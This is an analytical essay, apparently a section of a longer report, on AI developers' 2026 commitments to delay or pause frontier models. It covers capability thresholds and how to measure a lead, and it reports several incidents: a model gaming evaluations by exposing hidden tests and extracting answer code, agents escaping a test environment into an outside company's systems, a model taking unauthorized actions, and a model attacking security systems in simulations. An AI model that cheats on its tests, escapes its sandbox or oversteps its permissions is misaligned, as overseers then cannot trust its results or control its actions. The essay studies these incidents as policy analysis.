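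For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer's "strong argument" establish two things. The first is that no group of users, even one backed by a leading state, and no malicious insider, even the chief executive, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The second is that training has not given the developer's models dangerous goals, or that they are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic expects the first to require security at roughly the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. A company that is not already near this standard could need a long delay to reach it.

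The appendix leaves a large gap. Suppose a rival with weak protections is three months behind Anthropic. Anthropic is not "in the lead" in the required sense, because the rival will soon have a highly capable model. The scenario about strong safety measures does not apply either, because every competitor must be able to make the strong argument and this rival cannot. The appendix therefore does not commit Anthropic to delay in what is probably the most dangerous kind of race. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix, which leaves it free to decide either way.

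### When a model counts as "highly capable"

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development. A model can cross it in two ways.

1. Replacing the staff. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. Dramatic acceleration. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and automated research is a plausible reason for a substantial part of the doubling.

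To meet the acceleration test, progress must be at double both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research and the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models without such a contribution. Anthropic must also consider whether more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity might explain the faster progress. Finally, it must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

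Anthropic defines doubling as fitting two years of normal progress into one. In its example, a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of its training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubled progress would then mean 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

If computing power still grows only 3-fold in the year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81. That is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), which the researchers and their AI systems would have to make in one year to double progress overall.

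The wording has changed twice since February. In Version 3.0, Anthropic wrote of compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one, which could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the rate of progress. It called this a clarification, but the change ruled out the test that is easier to meet. Researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they may still have to wait for computers.

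The July rewrite dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without the tools, but stays at 9-fold with them. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, since 9-fold progress would otherwise have taken two years, but the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue at the same speed. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors.

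That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but under it AI could do most of the research at Anthropic without any of its models being "highly capable". Anthropic acknowledged in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took judgments "more subjective than we would like". Because the appendix takes its definition from the threshold, each rewrite of the threshold also changes when Anthropic has promised to delay.

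### How much delay a lead can buy

Anthropic's duty to delay in the lead scenario ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose a rival will have a highly capable model in L months, the smallest lead Anthropic would still call significant is S months, and Anthropic needs D months to complete its argument for safety. If the rival keeps its pace and Anthropic makes no progress while it waits, Anthropic must delay for D months or L − S months, whichever is shorter.

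If Anthropic has a nine-month lead, the minimum significant lead is three months and the safety work takes twelve months, Anthropic must wait six months and may then resume with half the work unfinished. A delay can therefore never outlast the lead that justifies it, and it is least likely to allow enough time for the hardest safety problems. A six-month delay could still be very valuable, particularly if most of the risk comes from problems that take a few months to fix. However, the appendix gives no figure for the minimum significant lead, so Anthropic could shorten the delay by deciding that a four-month lead was not significant.

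Anthropic also has to know what its rivals are doing. The requirement is clear evidence that *no* competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and this gets harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals and is 90% sure about each of them. If the four are independent, the chance that none will soon have such a model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which few people would call clear evidence. To be 90% sure about all four, it would have to be over 97% sure about each. (Rivals that depend on the same chips and ideas would tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure may be somewhat better than 66%.)

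Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay when it is unsure about its rivals. It acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment. Ending a delay also requires less evidence than starting one. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" about every competitor to start a delay, but it can end one if its belief about its lead changes, which might happen because of a rumor about one rival's unreleased model. A trigger like this will rarely start a delay by mistake, but it will often fail to start one when it should.

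OpenAI's promise could make Anthropic's more useful. If OpenAI were the nearest rival and stood down, the next competitor might be much further behind, and Anthropic would have more time to spend on safety. But the two promises could also work against each other. Delaying would lower Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years. If that chance fell below the even odds that OpenAI gave as an example of a trigger, OpenAI could go on competing. If the two companies were level, Anthropic would not have to delay, and OpenAI would not have to stand down unless its clause applies whenever a rival is close to AGI.

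### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release a model. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally learn of these decisions afterwards.

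As an important exception, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because other developers' systems already impose similar risks. A company that denies having a significant lead is quite likely to need this argument, so the exception could take the decision away from the two officers when it matters most.

The independence of the board and trust is less certain. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally elects a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole. Dario Amodei is a founder, a director and the chief executive. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board also approves changes to the policy, including its appendix,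 in consultation with the trust.

Outside reviewers can criticize but cannot order a delay. Anthropic must get an external review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The trust approves the reviewers and can request further reviews. It had not requested one of the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

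Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and must discuss in them whether it has crossed its capability thresholds. It has to compare itself with competitors only if it judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high and relies partly on the risks its rivals impose. The policy doesn't require it to publish a finding on whether it has a significant lead, so outsiders could miss the start or end of a delay under the appendix.

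### Did the lead scenario apply in 2026?

The most obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from release in April. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes it as capable of finding more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Although withholding it looks a lot like a leader slowing down, skill at hacking does not make a model "highly capable" under the policy, which counts only the automation of AI research.

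According to Anthropic's own findings, none of its models had crossed that threshold by the summer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. The lead scenario could have applied in April or August only if Anthropic had expected a highly capable model imminently and had been sure of where its rivals stood.

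In August, Anthropic also disclosed a stronger, unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first if it did not also pause internally. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research and may extend its lead by doing so, which is a good reason for the appendix to cover development as well as deployment.

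*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer because of two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Such a pause responds to a danger in the company's own systems, so it would make sense whether or not the company was ahead.

By then Anthropic's models were close to the research threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking they had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the August report implied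 a 1.97-fold acceleration. In the policy's own example, that is about 76-fold growth in a year, and 81-fold growth counts as a doubling. When the measurement is this close to the threshold, whether the models have crossed it depends on choices about method that reasonable people can make differently.

Outsiders cannot check most of those choices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If that is right, publishing the proof of Anthropic's lead would shrink that lead.

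Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks. In its prospectus of October 26, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, although it had not found that any current model exceeded it. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, adds that the company was also considering revising its scaling policy to ensure that humans stay in control of frontier development. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, according to Zinner, it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

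These two statements are compatible because the acceleration test covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes. Acting on an expectation makes sense because test scores show faster research only after it has happened. The determination arguably meets one of the lead scenario's two conditions, that Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. But Anthropic did not identify the future models or give a date for them, so it could still argue that no such model was imminent. The other condition requires clear evidence about rivals, which a determination about Anthropic's own research does not provide. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

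On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause resembles what the appendix would require of a leader, but Amodei gave a different justification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps toward following rules that he wants legislators to adopt for everyone. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the field.

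How long a pause should last depends on the reason for it. Under the appendix, Anthropic could resume as soon as a rival came close. If it paused because its safety measures were behind, a rival's progress would not be a reason to resume. On December 2, Anthropic still listed Version 3.4 as its current policy, with the July threshold and the appendix in force.

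## Measuring who is ahead and how close AGI is: the labs in late 2026

Applying Anthropic's promise requires knowing how far ahead Anthropic is, and applying OpenAI's requires knowing how close a rival is to AGI. Late 2026 is a fair test of whether an outsider could know either, because in those months both companies published figures that AI developers had almost always kept secret.

### Turning test scores into a lead in months

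The best public measure of who is ahead is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A single test no longer separates the leading models once they get nearly everything right. The index combines 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both.

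The method comes from school testing, where students who took different exams have to be compared. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, which is its score on the index, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The share of a benchmark that a model should get right is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

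ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Models at 140 and 150 should score 25% and 72% on it, an easy difference to see, but models at 169 and 174 should score 99.3% and 99.8%. Only the hardest benchmarks can separate today's leaders, so comparing them relies on much less evidence than the full set of 41 benchmarks would provide.

The gap in months is the gap in points divided by the yearly rise in the best score, times 12. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The table uses this rate for each company's best released model in Epoch's data of September 1, 2026.

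| Company | Best released model | Score | 90% range | Months behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 | 5.4 |
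| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 | 6.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level. If OpenAI had stood down that day, Anthropic's nearest rival by this measure would have been the Chinese company Moonshot, more than four months behind. The figures went out of date two days later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Epoch's newsletter of November 11 gave it a score of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the 5-point gap is a lead of about 4.3 months.

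That figure is much less exact than it looks. The 90% ranges for the summer's leading models extend about three points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of nearly 2. Epoch's September data do not cover Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so assume a standard error of 2 for each, and assume that the two errors are independent. The standard error of the gap is then √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% range for the gap runs from −0.5 to 10.5 points. In months, Anthropic's lead was somewhere between roughly zero and nine. (Independence probably makes the range too wide. Some of the uncertainty is about how far the scale stretches above GPT-5's 150, and that would move both scores together.)

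The yearly rise is uncertain too. Epoch's trend implied a best score of 168 by November 12, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. The 5-point gap amounts to only three months if progress has sped up to 20 points a year, but to ten months at the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without reasoning.

Published scores also change, because Epoch recalculates the index as results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, three points less than it had in November. Comparing Fable 5.2's score with Astra's old one would have shown a lead of nearly seven months. A contract that used the index would have to specify the version and date.

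By November 17, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 with a lead of 4.3 months, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) treats the two as joint leaders. The lead could disappear that quickly because the calculation estimates how long the field would take to close the gap at its usual pace, starting from the best model a rival has released, and OpenAI's unreleased work was already well past that point.

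### Other measures, other leaders

Which of the two companies was ahead in September depended on who measured. Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind on the software engineering benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has its own index of agentic work, coding and reasoning. Vellum, a software company, quotes scores from that index that put Astra behind three Claude models. But Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that Astra led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the harder coding tests.

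| Measure, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, all benchmarks | 166 | 164 | OpenAI |
| Epoch index, software engineering | 164 | 167 | Anthropic |
| Artificial Analysis index | 61.2 | 65.7 | Anthropic |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 55.8% | OpenAI |

These results may all be right, because the two indexes weigh different skills and a company may be ahead in one and behind in another. But neither promise specifies a skill, so a company that doesn't want to stand down could choose whichever measure suits it. For Anthropic's promise, software engineering is probably the most relevant skill, because the promise concerns models that automate AI research.

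METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert needs to do it. METR estimates this time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had reached a time horizon of about one work week by November, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

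Because time horizons grow by doubling, one model's lead over another in months is 3.6 × log₂(ratio of their time horizons). A model with a 50-hour time horizon is therefore about 1.2 months ahead of one with a 40-hour time horizon. Measurement errors can be this large. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, the same as a drop from 50 hours to 40.

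Models can also cheat on the tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model submitted code that revealed the hidden tests in one task and extracted source code containing the expected answer in another. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and warned that the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. METR evaluates public models when it has the capacity, sometimes long after release, and skips some. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

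Chips and power stations are hard to hide, but computing power has become a poor guide to which model is best. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that led the field, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Better algorithms now contribute so much that a company could stay at the frontier without training a larger model. Total computing power still matters for the longer race, because companies need it to run experiments and generate training data.

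### Loss and perplexity

The newest proxy is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is its loss on that word. The average over a long text is the model's loss.

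Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely words each time.

On November 22, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. 机器之心 lists some of the losses: 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released. The corresponding perplexities are 2.47, 2.14 and 2.08.

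*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), uses OpenAI's loss measurements for 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The cause of this is in some doubt. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. In that case the new rate may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small.

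The cause matters when converting a lead into months. OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about two months of progress at the recent rate and about sixteen months at the old rate.

Loss is even harder to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic published its own losses on December 4, but Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 doesn't show that it is better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss was 0.761. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Both curves have become much steeper in 2026, which shows that both companies are speeding up but not which is ahead.

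Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that is a 19-month difference that doesn't show up in the loss. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a ranking by loss would put them in the wrong order.

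### What public scores miss

Unreleased models are the biggest blind spot. Anthropic published scores for three of them alongside its losses, using its own version of Epoch's index, and these scores change the comparison a great deal. The table is based on the assumption that the rate of 14 points a year also applies to Anthropic's version.

| Comparison, November 2026 | Gap in points | Anthropic's lead |
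|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Epoch's index | about 0 | about 0 |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's version | 3.0 | 2.6 months |
| Anthropic's best unreleased model and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's version | 9.9 | 8.5 months |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's best unreleased models | unknown | unknown |

The last comparison is the one that matters for both promises, but Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. The 8.5-month figure is almost certainly too high, because it comes from comparing an unreleased Anthropic model with a released OpenAI one. Anthropic also tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at publicly available settings, which might explain part of the 3-point gap in the second comparison.

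Outsiders had known for months that OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in September, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A proof like that shows that a model is very good at mathematics, but it doesn't provide a score that anyone could compare with those of Anthropic's models.

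Public scores also lag behind companies' internal models. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which customers received in November, so by this measure outsiders were about three months behind. The delay grows when a company holds a model back for safety testing, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Careful companies therefore look further behind than they are. If Anthropic's pause in releases lasts, its public scores will stay the same while its internal models may keep improving, and it could appear to have lost a lead that it still has.

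A benchmark score can depend more on the test settings than on the model. In ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, a model has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its own goals, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* notes that the same model scored 62.7% with the test's standard interface. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. The first score is useful for judging what the model can do with good support and the second for comparing it with rivals, but someone writing a trigger would have to choose between them.

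Companies can also train models on the kinds of task that tests contain. Epoch AI looked for a speedup in four measures of progress and did not find one in WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the rise in other scores comes from practice at particular kinds of work and may not carry over to the rest of the economy.

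### Has AGI arrived?

No score on Epoch's scale marks AGI, so the index cannot settle how close anyone is to it.

Curi and colleagues report that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its leaders said AGI had arrived or nearly arrived, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke openly of its arrival. Both companies have an interest in saying so, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips it runs on. But Astra could complete tasks that take a human expert about a week, and their claim would have sounded absurd two years earlier.

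Whether the claim is true depends on the definition of AGI. Under the Charter's definition, a system must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That is direct evidence against the claim, but it comes from a single research group whose work may be unusually hard to automate, and a supporter of the claim could answer that most paid work is more routine. Faisal reports a similar split in METR's November results, where models managed week-long tasks whose answers can be checked but fell short of people on work that requires judgment.

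*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, proposes a scored definition based on the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides those abilities into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the definition leaves out jobs and earnings, a model could do half the paid work in the economy and still fall short of AGI because it can't store new long-term memories. A model could also score 100% without being better than people at anything.

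Forecasters need definitions that somebody can check, and theirs differ from the others. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus is when one system will pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do very well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car from written instructions. GPT-6 Astra would need a capable robot to assemble the car, however good it is at office work. A companion question about "weakly general" AI refers to the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition that stopped running after 2019, so forecasters had to argue about what would count as an equivalent. The jet fuel contract had the same problem with its oil price listing.

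(OpenAI and Microsoft at one point used a definition based on profits, which would give yet another answer.)

So a reasonable person could say in late 2026 that AGI had arrived, if the term means a system better than most people at most tasks with a checkable answer, or that it had not, if the term means a system that an employer could use in place of a professional. The Charter's wording is closer to the second meaning, because an employer pays for the whole job, including the parts that require judgment.

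### Applying the promises to these data

OpenAI's promise covers a rival that comes close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI built AGI in September, as its leaders say, no rival can now build it first, and the promise has lapsed without ever applying. OpenAI could therefore escape the obligation by declaring that it has built AGI, although it has not made this argument.

If AGI has not arrived, the trigger depends on whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. The trend in time horizons is the best evidence that one does. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for two years, it would grow about 100-fold, from one work week to about two working years. A system that could complete two-year projects would probably satisfy the Charter's definition, unless it still lacked judgment. The trend could break, and METR is already finding the horizon harder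 to measure, but a forecaster would have good reasons to put Anthropic's chance above 50%.

If a rival only has to be close to AGI, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI's trigger was met in November 2026, provided that Anthropic counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious. If the rival has to be closer than OpenAI, the public scores show a tie, and it is unclear how the unreleased models compare. If the rival has to be more likely than not to reach AGI first, the condition almost certainly fails, because the two companies are level. An outsider could measure the companies' progress tolerably well and still be unable to say whether the promise applied, because OpenAI never settled what the promise meant.

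Anthropic's wording is clearer, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the remaining question is whether it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a model that met the threshold too. Epoch's index measures general capability, which is only a rough proxy for the ability to automate research, but it gives an idea of how strong that evidence could be.

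Here a lead counts as significant if it is at least three months, or 3.5 points, and each score still has an assumed standard error of 2. On November 11, a measured gap of 5 points made it about 96% likely that Fable 5.2 was better than GPT-6 Astra, but only about 70% likely that it was better by three months or more. Once GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2's score, the probability that Anthropic led by at least three months fell to about 11%. To be 90% sure of a three-month lead, Anthropic would have needed a measured lead of about six months. It never had a measured lead that large on Epoch's index that autumn, so on public evidence the lead scenario did not require a delay.

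Anthropic's unreleased model could change that conclusion. A gap of 9.9 points would easily pass the test if OpenAI had nothing better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does, and Anthropic doesn't know how good that model is. Since December 4, OpenAI has been able to test its own unreleased model and compare the result with the scores Anthropic published. Anthropic, which has promised to delay when it is ahead, therefore knows less about its lead than its main rival does. An evaluator with access to both companies' unreleased models could tell Anthropic how they compare, and both companies have committed to admitting evaluators of roughly this kind.

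## Danger thresholds inside one company: the OpenAI pauses of 2026

Twice in 2026, OpenAI held back parts of its work without needing to know how good anyone else's models were. Danger thresholds are attractive for this reason, and most frontier developers now have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. OpenAI's pauses show how one company acted on such a commitment.

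### High and Critical

The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three categories of ability, with two levels in each.

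| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one by itself |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security holes that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown holes in many well-defended systems by itself, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
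| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model at the High level needs strong security during development. In the first two categories, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it wrote the framework, so its instruction for all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

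On a literal reading, OpenAI can end that halt by writing the standard. It must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it didn't define "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this version clearly better than the one before, but criticizes OpenAI for not stating how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

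OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is also much higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the normal rate of progress, while OpenAI's speed test requires a fivefold increase over 2024. Two companies at the same stage could therefore disagree about whether they had to act.

OpenAI first runs automated tests to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed it. OpenAI can add slower studies by experts. The scores only inform a judgment based on all the evidence, although they resemble a formula trigger. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, makes that judgment and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can do so without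 waiting for the group. A board committee can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decisions.

### August: Astra and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described a second concern. After tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cybersecurity ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described how much work the company had stopped.

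| Date | What stopped or stayed on hold | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Individual pieces of work, as each met new security controls |
| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | Other Astra work, under monitoring |
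| August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and evaluations, with safety work given priority |
| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| September 3 | Nothing new | Public release of Astra |

Headlines about a halt were therefore only partly right. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported an indefinite training halt, although the two-week pause was already over. But she also quoted OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

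The break-in seems to have caused more of the stoppages than the Critical threshold did. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in and used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. The finding about Astra led OpenAI to add stricter controls and suspend only the work that didn't meet them. The framework's duty to halt had arguably not begun, because on August 7 Critical ability was only a possibility. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and on August 18 it still described that update as future work. It appears to have worked out its standard for Critical models during the weeks in which it was deciding what to stop.

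The evidence that Astra was dangerous is fairly strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, the model scored 100% on a test of turning known security holes into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those holes in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown holes. In trials led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

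The evidence for resuming work is weaker. OpenAI restarted the large run once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't publish a score or test that the run had to pass. It did publish results for Astra, which refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modeled on the July break-in, Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. These results are good reasons to think Astra is safer than Sol, but they are less relevant to the large run, which was meant to produce Astra's successors.

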